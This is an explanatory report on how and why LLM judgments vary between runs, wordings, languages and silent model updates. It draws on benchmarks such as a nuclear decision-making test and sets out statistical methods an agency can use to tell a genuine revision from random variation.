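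Near-ties are fairly easy to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent random inputs to commercial services three times each at the lowest available temperature, and kept the inputs that produced more than one answer. On most services they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find usable examples. They also proved that as the temperature approaches zero, an input whose top answers are tied becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in the model, while an input with one clear leader becomes insensitive to them.

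None of these tests used intelligence questions. But near-ties seem most likely when the evidence is balanced, and agencies tend to be asked about such cases. If the scores for "unlikely" and "likely" are 0.01 apart on the strait question, a few extra users on the server could change which word the analyst reads. The analyst would then see a new judgment even though the model's scores had barely changed. A tie between the two words also differs from an estimate that closure has an even chance. The directive has a separate term for that estimate, and neither run would have used it.

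### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the ordinary kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. The new kernels are slower because the chip can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. The company timed 1,000 short completions on one GPU using Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with an improved kernel for attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

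Others have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of a rival program, still labels the feature "beta". The slowdown can be much larger under heavier loads. Zhao and colleagues measured one step of generation for 32 simultaneous requests at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with their own system. Their system keeps most of the fast kernels and, during generation, pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the order of addition stays the same.

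Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly in ordinary batches, then have it check and correct them before sending them to the user. Suppose the server has generated three tokens. It recomputes them in a block of fixed size, where the order of addition never varies. If all three match, it releases them along with a fourth token that the check also produced. If the second doesn't match, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the check, discards the third and continues from there.

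This method would suit an agency because it adds work only for requests that need repeatability. The agency could check the runs behind a published judgment and skip the check for routine summaries. Even when every request needed checking, the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens in the workloads that Gond and colleagues tried.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties with extra training that penalised small gaps between the model's top two scores. Flips fell by 35%, but accuracy dropped by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points. They also tried a finer number format, which produced no flips in 32,640 choices but required roughly twice the memory and computation.

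In their measurements, the effect of batching also varied with text length. Batching changed none of the scores for 512-token texts, but at some batch sizes it changed more than half of the scores for 384-token texts. An agency that tested only a few documents of one length could therefore conclude that its system was perfectly repeatable, and then find that scores varied for longer or shorter cables.

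All these guarantees have limits. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the hardware, software, number format and way of splitting the model across chips stay the same. Changing the number of GPUs that share a model also changes the order of addition, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes a separate set of kernels for that problem. According to *Vosti* (2026), fixed kernels are not enough if the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations feeds them different inputs. Two agencies that run the same prompt on their own machines may therefore get different answers, even with deterministic settings on.

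### When the system searches for its own evidence

So far, the folder of reports has been treated as fixed. In many current systems, called agents, the model's output can trigger actions such as a database search, and the results go back into the model as new input. A different word in a search query can retrieve different documents, and the next query depends on those documents.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that answers questions from a company's product documentation. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times with the same settings and document collection. The agent found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

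The researchers then looked for the step where runs first diverged in each pair whose answers another model had judged to differ in substance. Most often this was retrieval, which accounted for 43.9% of the pairs. In 20.1%, the runs started with different numbers of searches. For example, when asked about administrative and usage reports, one run started with four searches, including one on audit logs, and another started with three narrower ones. Only 18.0% of the pairs followed the same path until the final text, although in 185 of those pairs the two answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact.

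These shares come from one system and depend on the thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose for counting two steps as different. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of research agents, provides similar evidence. Scores barely varied across three runs when the models received fixed material, but varied more when they had to search for it.

Search engines also add variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) repeated 100 Google queries and found that the results differed noticeably even after a short interval, and more so after a week.

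For the change standard, search makes the false explanation more convincing. Suppose Monday's run searches for shipping news, finds an insurer's note that traffic is normal, and concludes that closure is "unlikely". Tuesday's run searches for naval activity, finds a report of mines on the coast, and concludes "likely". The colleague can name a real document that led to the new answer, and may write in good faith that new information caused the change. But if the report on the mines was already in the archive on Monday, it was new only to Tuesday's run. To explain the change accurately, the colleague would have to say that Monday's search missed the report.

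### Changes behind a fixed product name

The model itself may also have changed between Monday and Tuesday. The provider of a commercial model can change it without changing its name or telling users. The best-known early study, from 2023, compared versions of ChatGPT that were publicly known to differ, so it could not measure how often unannounced changes occur.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for changes over more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Batching always makes these probabilities fluctuate a little, so the team flagged a change only when the daily average shifted far beyond its usual range.

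The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, across seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

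The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a change in what the model predicts after the letter "x" does not necessarily affect its judgment about a strait. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the service splits text. Still, the findings show that a model keeping the same name is weak evidence that the system behind it has not changed. Fixing the seed and the order of addition does not prevent differences caused by a system change, because the same request now goes through a different calculation. An agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can at least keep the parameters and software fixed, and would know the date of any update.

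### A repeatable run is still one draw

Deterministic serving is useful because it makes a run repeatable. An inspector can enter Monday's exact prompt and get Monday's exact text. This works even above temperature zero, since SGLang and vLLM both let the user set a seed. But the seed fixes the result of the draw without changing the probabilities. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a seed that selects "likely" will select it every time, even though most other seeds would select a different token.

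The answer also depends on the exact input. If the colleague types "before the end of December" instead of "this year", the scores change slightly, which may reverse the order of two nearly tied options. This is prompt sensitivity, a change in the answer caused by a change of wording, order or format that should not matter. Batch-invariant kernels do not prevent it, because they guarantee the same output only for the same input. Even on a perfectly deterministic server, one wording could always return "unlikely" while the other always returned "likely". An agency that tested only by repeating its own prompt would record complete agreement and miss this difference.

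## How far judgments move between runs and between wordings

Published measurements of how often a judgment changes between runs differ widely. In a test on nuclear crises, all five runs of the same model gave the same answer to fewer than half of the questions. In a study of business forecasts, repeated runs gave almost the same number each time. The studies used different models and settings, but much of the gap seems to be explained by how close their questions were to the borderline between two answers.

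### Five runs of the same nuclear crisis

The largest of these tests comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, a state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The other 75 cover arms control, proliferation (whether a state should seek nuclear weapons) and non-proliferation (how strongly it should act against another state's nuclear programme), with 25 each.

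In one escalation scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model advises that state and must pick one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was deciding and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

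All five runs agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts, and four of the five agreed on another 24%. Two runs picked at random would therefore have differed on roughly a third of the prompts, so an analyst who asked the same question twice would often have had a changed answer to explain.

Many of the changes were serious. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

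| Model | Escalation: all five runs agree | Escalation: nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed | Arms control: all five agree | Non-proliferation: all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 86% | 67% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% | 63% |
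| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% | 48% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 65% | 63% |

In the proliferation scenarios all five runs agreed on 99% of prompts, because the models almost always advised against seeking the weapons.

DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in about 20% of its escalation responses, the second-highest rate among the eight models. However, 78% of those answers came from prompts on which other runs of DeepSeek chose something non-nuclear, so a reader who saw one such answer would have been wrong to treat it as the model's consistent answer. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent escalation responses and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

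### Correcting for agreement by chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare across these domains, because the number of options differs. If a model picked at random, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time with two options, as in arms control, but only 0.2% of the time with five. Jensen and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

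Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between runs on the same prompt, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled among the prompts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If half of a model's answers across all arms-control prompts are "cooperate" and half are "do not cooperate", two answers drawn from the whole pool will differ about 50% of the time. If two runs on the same prompt differ 20% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60.

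Researchers can also choose what counts as disagreement. For escalation, the team treated the two conventional options as one answer and the two nuclear options as another, so threatening a nuclear strike in one run and launching one in another counted as agreement. For non-proliferation, the team counted answers further apart on the scale as a larger disagreement.

In escalation, alpha ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini. Across the eight models, it averaged 0.64 in escalation and 0.63 in both arms control and non-proliferation. The three domains are about equal on this measure, although escalation looked much less stable on raw agreement. Part of the raw difference must come from the number of options, and escalation compares better on alpha partly because of the lenient rule about nuclear threats and nuclear use.

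Alpha can also mislead, because it can be low even when runs almost always agree. In the proliferation scenarios, DeepSeek's runs all agreed on practically every prompt, yet its alpha was 0.00. If 99% of all answers are the same, two answers drawn at random from the pool differ only about 2% of the time, so a few stray answers bring observed disagreement close to the level expected by chance. An agency testing its own system would need both figures, because a system that answered "unlikely" to everything would have perfect raw agreement.

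### What the nuclear figures leave open

The researchers shuffled the options before each of the five runs so that a model's tendency to favour a particular position would not distort its totals. Their figures therefore reflect both random sampling and sensitivity to option order, a form of prompt sensitivity.

The models' preference for certain answer positions was weak in the escalation domain, where each of the five positions drew between 16.5% and 22.7% of answers, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The preference was stronger in arms control, where Llama picked whichever option came second 65% of the time. The four models that most favoured the second option (Llama, Qwen, GPT and ERNIE) had an average alpha of 0.55 in that domain, against 0.71 for the other four. Option order probably caused some of the disagreement that looks random.

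The team also ran every model at temperature 1. A lower setting would probably have raised agreement.

The multiple-choice format may have exaggerated the changes. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses in the other domains. The alternatives the models wrote mostly combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A model that would recommend such a mixture in free text has to pick one part of it from a fixed list, and could easily pick a different part on the next run.

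The problem also occurs with free text. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of free-form answers in military crisis simulations, in which Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

No people answered the nuclear scenarios, so nobody knows whether experts would agree with themselves more often than the models did. The researchers did not say what level of agreement would be acceptable. The models recommended actions, whereas the change standard covers judgments about the world. Other studies from 2026 already use newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

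### Forecasts that barely moved

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) found far more stability between runs. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate that person's optimism about the U.S. economy from 0 to 100. They did this for 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025, requesting each forecast three times with the same prompt. About 96% of the variance in the scores lay between cases and 4% between repeated runs. The standard deviation of the three scores for one prompt averaged 2.22 points. The model could also search the web, which is another possible source of differences between runs.

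The 96% figure depends partly on how much the cases differed. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about 16 points across the whole sample, so shifts of two or three points accounted for little of the total variance. If every executive had been equally optimistic, the same shifts would have accounted for nearly all of it. The 2.22-point figure is more useful to an agency because it shows how far a single forecast is likely to move.

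The prompts also helped keep the answers steady. For executives who had answered recent surveys, the prompts included up to twelve of the person's past scores and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person. The instructions described the person's scores as a "strong prior" and included the phrase "continuity matters". An analyst who pasted last month's published judgment into the prompt would probably get steadier answers too, but would risk the bias toward old judgments that the objectivity standard warns against.

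### Changes close to the dividing line

Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so we can see how far an estimate moved even when the answer stayed the same. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the decision model Jev five times on the same set of students' chemistry answers. Jev gave the probability that an answer met a criterion, and anything above 50% counted as a yes. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once.

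The probabilities moved much more often than the verdicts. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev picked the same option in all three runs on 98.1% of 1,273 questions, but its full set of probabilities stayed the same on only 44.6%. The probability of the chosen answer moved by about 0.014 on average between two runs, and a change that small can alter the answer only when two options are almost level. Across the 13 decision models in that study, agreement over three runs ranged from 92.3% to 100%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave five decision models the same 50 comparisons twice. Four repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96%. The paper also reports that results which depend on a probability threshold are slightly noisier. The directive's likelihood bands have six internal thresholds, so there are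 more points at which a small movement would change the band.

Models that write text are less steady at similar tasks, probably because their arguments can diverge before they reach a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, twice and found that 71 of 82 verdicts matched. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two chatbot answers, ten times for each of 50 prompts, at temperature zero. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that reaching 95% required a majority vote of 11 runs.

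The Gemini test had the same overall winner in all ten reruns, so an agency that looked only at a system's total score would have seen perfect stability. But the change standard applies to each major judgment separately, so a steady average is little help to an analyst whose one judgment has changed.

A model's consistency can vary with the kind of question. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object faces real damage. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Nine models answered 285 such prompts four times each, at their lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two choices on 92% of the prompts, compared with 25% for MiniMax M3.

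The researchers then removed the conflict in two sets of control scenes. One set replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, and the other put the person or animal in real danger. All nine models became steadier in both sets, with no switch on 60% to 100% of the prompts, though these figures are rough because each set had only ten prompts. Variation was greatest where two considerations conflicted, which fits the account of near-ties between tokens.

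Four human raters chose the object in every dilemma, and the models did not. The raters' agreement is a flawed baseline, because reviewers had screened the scenes partly by whether they would save the object first themselves. Scenes likely to divide people were therefore less likely to be included.

Intelligence questions are probably more like these dilemmas than like the controls, since an agency has little reason to commission analysis when all the evidence supports the same conclusion. The nearest test on actual intelligence material is an older study. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) used 350 reports on state-linked hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words each. It found that models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral were inconsistent when asked repeatedly for information about a group, such as its country of origin.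 A question like that has a correct answer, so balanced evidence can't explain the inconsistency.

### Wordings that should not matter

A test of prompt sensitivity has to separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the variation between runs of the same prompt. If an agency asks about the strait in two wordings, once each, and gets different answers, it has little evidence that the wording caused the difference.

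Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. They changed the grammar of 239 statements about public policy while trying to keep the meaning, for example by putting a sentence into the passive. Four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with each version 30 times on a seven-point scale.

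The researchers split the variance in the ratings into variance between policies, between versions of the same policy, and between repeated answers to the same text. They converted each variance *V* into a typical gap in points on the rating scale, √(2*V*), because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. For Gemma-3-4B, the typical gap was 2.1 to 2.3 points between policies, 0.6 to 1.2 between versions that kept the meaning, and 0.2 to 0.4 between repeated answers. The order was the same in the other models, although the larger model in each family was less sensitive to wording than the smaller one.

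The content of the question therefore had the greatest effect, as it should, but wording had a greater effect than sampling. An agency that only repeated one wording would miss the variation caused by wording.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small models, with 7 billion parameters each, on school science questions. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when another model had paraphrased the questions. Sampling cannot explain the drop, because the models answered at temperature zero. The drop may overstate the effect of rewording, since a manual check found that some paraphrases had added or left out information. On Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark, the performance of leading models fell by up to 12% after changes that kept the meaning.

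There is less evidence that rewording has no effect, and most of it comes with conditions. In the policy study, at least one kind of rewrite never reversed the stance of three of the four models. That result covered only statements on which the model leaned clearly one way in both versions. A clear lean seems to make an answer less likely to change with rewording, just as it makes random variation less likely to change it.

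Li and colleagues also used paraphrases as a control, but they reworded sentences in the model's reasoning rather than the question. When they replaced a claim that living things come before property with a neutral sentence, three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the claim did not cause this drop. Paraphrasing did have some effect in a related test, where rewording one model's earlier statements about risk lowered its rate of choosing the object from 97% to 91%.

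Prompt sensitivity may occur because models spread prompts with the same meaning apart internally instead of grouping them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found this pattern in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### Wordings that ask a different question

A changed answer is a fault only if the two wordings mean the same thing. The largest shifts in the nuclear benchmark came from changing the country the model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, 31% of escalation responses were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. These states have different forces and doctrines, so a good adviser might well tell them different things. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The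 benchmark cannot show which differences are justified.

The sentences that raised the stakes are harder to classify. One version of each escalation prompt added that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a statistically significant effect only on DeepSeek, raising its rate by 5.4 points.

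The report of a threat to national survival is new information, and a careful adviser could reasonably respond to it. The fact that some officials favour a strike is much weaker evidence about whether a strike is wise. The researchers never added the first sentence without the second, so the 8.3 points cannot be divided between them, and it would be wrong to call the whole figure prompt sensitivity.

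Small grammatical changes can alter the question. One policy statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the door. A rewrite began "It is the vaccination certificate that", which suggests that organisers should not request anything else. Someone who agreed with the original could hesitate over that version, so part of the wording effect in Huang and colleagues' data may be a proper response to a slightly different claim.

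The wording of the strait question needs the same care. "This year" and "before the end of December" mean the same thing, but by October "this year" and "in the next twelve months" cover very different periods. A model that then answered "unlikely" for this year and "likely" for the next twelve months could be consistent.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the sensitivity that researchers report comes from how they read a model's answer. In many tests, software calculates how likely the model would be to continue the question with each listed answer and counts the most likely one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. The result therefore depends on each option's exact wording as well as its meaning.

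In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both sets saw the same facts. Under standard scoring on a set of easy science questions, the smallest English model beat its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 percentage points. When the two models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

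To reduce this effect, the team wrote several paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable wording. The differences between the matched models then fell below one point. Rewording the correct answer also changed the scores of larger open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

The argument concerns the wording of answers, so it does not explain away changes caused by rewording a question. It also matters less to an analyst who reads a written answer than to a researcher comparing benchmark scores. But it would matter to an agency that took judgments directly from token probabilities, because the directive allows two terms for each likelihood band. Suppose a model gives "likely" a probability of 40%, "unlikely" 30% and "improbable" 15%. Software that took the most probable term would report "likely", although "unlikely" and "improbable" mean the same thing in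 the directive and have a combined probability of 45%. The software would have to add the probabilities of the two terms in each band, because scoring each band by its more probable term would still return "likely".

### The language of the question

Agencies work with material in many languages. Translating a question tests whether a model's judgment depends on wording, because a translation changes every word but is meant to preserve the meaning. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models a 62-item political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. They then ranked the models on an economic scale and a social scale. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order.

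Some of those swaps were between models that were nearly level, so a small shift was enough. The general pattern held with independent translations, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the translation or questionnaire. This makes it hard to say how much of the effect comes from the language and how much from the particular wording.

The same paper describes a contrary result from Weeber and colleagues (2026), who tested models on 239 policy statements in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. They kept only the six of fifteen models that passed robustness checks, which would tend to favour stable answers. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. Language clearly can matter, but none of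 these studies tested whether it changes an estimate of how likely an event is.

### From a small spread to a new likelihood term

Suppose a model's runs are independent, and its estimates of the chance that the strait will close follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. That is about the spread between runs of a forecasting system called AuditForecast.

If the average estimate is 0.53, the edge of the "likely" band at 0.55 is half a standard deviation away. About 30.9% of runs will land above it. Another 2.3% will fall below 0.45, into "unlikely", and the remaining 66.9% will stay in "roughly even chance". The probability that two runs get the same term is 0.309² + 0.023² + 0.669², or about 0.54, so they get different terms about 46% of the time.

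If the average is 0.675, the middle of the "likely" band, the nearest edge is more than three standard deviations away. Two runs then get different terms less than 1% of the time, even though the numbers vary as much as before.

| Average estimate | Term for the average | Chance that two runs get different terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | unlikely | under 1% |
| 0.50 | roughly even chance | 36% |
| 0.53 | roughly even chance | 46% |
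| 0.55 | on the edge of "likely" | 51% |
| 0.60 | likely | 19% |
| 0.675 | likely | under 1% |

The "roughly even chance" band is only ten percentage points wide, so two runs give different terms more than a third of the time even when their average is at its exact centre. Even a steadier model, with the spread that Graham and colleagues measured (equivalent to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1), would give different terms 30% of the time at an average of 0.53.

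Differences in wording add to this variation. Suppose a harmless rephrasing moves the average from 0.53 to 0.59, a plausible shift given that baseline forecasts moved by about that much in one experiment on false news. One run of each wording would then produce different terms about 63% of the time, compared with 46% for two runs of the original. An analyst who saw only one answer to each wording could not tell whether the rephrasing or chance had changed the term.

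## How to tell a revision from random variation

One answer from Monday and one from Tuesday rarely show whether a system's judgment has changed. An agency must treat them as samples and check whether they differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, it must work out how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from a new model or wording. Both steps need extra runs, which also let an analyst choose the answer they prefer.

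### How large a shift chance can produce

Suppose nothing changes between Monday and Tuesday, and a system's estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier examples. The variances of two independent runs add, so the difference between the runs has a standard deviation of √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057. On a bell curve, 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × 0.057, or about 0.11. A shift of less than 11 percentage points between two single runs is therefore within the range of chance at the conventional 95% level. Even a move from "unlikely" to "likely" may be, since it can be as small as ten points.

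A smaller shift does not prove that the judgment stayed the same. If new evidence raised the system's average estimate by five points, comparing two single runs would detect the change only about 14% of the time.

More runs on each side make the comparison sharper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs to tell two models apart. For repeated runs on a single question, it becomes:

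*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of runs on each side, *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, and *δ* is the smallest shift the agency wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size *δ*. To detect a five-point shift (*δ* = 0.05) when *σ* is 0.04, the agency needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.0016 / 0.0025, or about 10 runs on each side. If *σ* is 0.10, it needs about 63.

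| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per side for a 2-point shift | For a 5-point shift | For a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 63 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 392 | 63 | 16 |

The top row uses the spread that Graham and colleagues measured. The formula assumes the agency already knows *σ*. If the agency has to estimate *σ* from the same few runs, it needs somewhat more of them.

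Extra runs on Tuesday can't make up for missing runs on Monday. If only one run survives from Monday and the agency can't repeat it, the threshold can't fall below about eight points (1.96 × 0.04), however many times the colleague asks on Tuesday. It is therefore worth repeating the run before publishing the first judgment.

An agency that checks many judgments should also expect false alarms. If it compares 20 unchanged judgments at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

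Some systems return only a term, such as "likely", so the agency has to compare how often each term appears. Suppose "likely" comes up in three of ten runs on Monday and seven of ten on Tuesday. By a standard test, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so it isn't clear evidence of a revision. If the counts were two and eight, the figure would be about 2%.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as an easier way to get steady answers, because a small change in the underlying probabilities could then look like a complete reversal, as with near-ties. Miller recommends reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly when the model answers without writing an argument first, and averaging repeated runs when it does write one.

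### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging *n* independent runs divides the random variance by *n*, so the first few runs help most. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had a model play 30 traders reading each of 293 European Central Bank press conferences, and measured how much their forecasts disagreed. A single run had a reliability of 0.1 to 0.5, on the scale researchers used for human raters of intelligence reports. The average of ten runs reached about 0.75. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, also reports diminishing returns after a handful of runs, and the system uses ten per question.

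Averaging improves accuracy much less than consistency. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity and compared single forecasts with the average of ten. Averaging reduced the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. It reduced inconsistency by 76% on one measure, which is based on whether the probabilities that an event will and will not happen add up to one.

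These figures also give a rough estimate of the spread between runs. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the random part of the squared error, so a fall of 0.010 implies a variance of about 0.011 and a standard deviation of about 0.10. The 63-run case in the table may therefore be realistic for a system that searches the web.

The error that remains comes partly from the unpredictability of events and partly from mistakes that every run shares. If a model always mistakes a routine naval exercise for preparations to lay mines, a hundred runs will produce similar estimates that are all too high. In tests on rough numerical estimates, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that the errors of different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.95. At 0.70, averaging ten answers would reduce the typical error by only 15%,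 and averaging a thousand by 16%.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope because their errors are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

Shared bias matters less for detecting a revision than for getting the answer right. If a model overstates the risk of closure by ten points on both days, the error cancels when the agency subtracts one average from the other. But if the agency changes models between the two days, the difference between the models' biases will look like a revision.

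The median, or middle value, is less affected by stray runs than the average. If nine runs give 0.40 and one gives 0.95, the average is 0.455, which falls in the "roughly even chance" band, while the median is 0.40. But when there are no stray runs, it takes about 50% more runs for the median to be as precise as the average. Neither is a good summary if the runs form two groups. Suppose half the runs give 0.65 based on the navy's capabilities, and the other half give 0.35 based on the government's need for oil revenue. The average is 0.50, which no run produced, and the analyst would learn more by comparing the two arguments.

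### Dividing a change between evidence and model

By the time an agency returns to a question, it may have both new reports and a new model. To separate their effects, it can run the old and new evidence on both the old and the new model. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, set out this design for any system whose inputs and internal workings have both changed. Suppose the average estimates for the strait are:

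| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| New evidence | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The published judgment has gone from 0.40 to 0.58, or from "unlikely" to "likely". If the agency changes the evidence first, the estimate rises 5 points to 0.45, and the new model then adds 13. If it changes the model first, the estimate rises 12 points to 0.52, and the new evidence then adds 6. The evidence therefore accounts for 5 or 6 of the 18 points. The figure depends on the order because the new reports raise the new model's estimate slightly more than the old model's.

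Budhathoki and colleagues average the results from the two orders, which gives 5.5 points to the evidence and 12.5 to the model. The shares always add up to the total change, and a cause that did not change gets a share of zero.

The order hardly matters in this example, but it can matter a lot. Suppose the new reports are in a language that only the new model can read. The estimate is 0.40 in every combination except new evidence with the new model, where it is 0.58. Changing the evidence first assigns all 18 points to the model, and changing the model first assigns all 18 to the evidence. Averaging the two orders assigns nine points to each, but it would be more accurate to say that the change required both the new evidence and the new model.

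Budhathoki and colleagues accept that a natural order can replace the average when one exists. An agency that installed its new model in June and received the reports in July has such an order. It could run the new model on the old evidence in June, publish any change that the model caused, and treat any further change in July as the effect of the reports.

To explain the 18-point rise honestly, an analyst would attribute about a third of it to new reporting and the rest to a change of model. The change of model counts as different reasoning only if the analyst finds out why the new model gives 0.52 on the old evidence, and agrees that it takes account of something important that the old model missed.

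Each figure in the table also has to be an average of several runs. With one run per cell and a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95% margin on the 5.5-point effect estimated for the evidence is about plus or minus 8 points, so the reports might have had no effect. With ten runs per cell, or 40 in all, the margin falls to 2.5 points.

The two shares can hide changes that cancel out. In an example from Budhathoki and colleagues, the input changes from +1 to −1 while the system changes from returning its input to returning the opposite. The output is 1 both times, and the averaged method gives both causes a share of zero. Similarly, alarming new reports and a more cautious new model could leave the strait judgment at "unlikely". An analyst who looked only at the final answer would report that nothing had changed, so examining all four figures is better.

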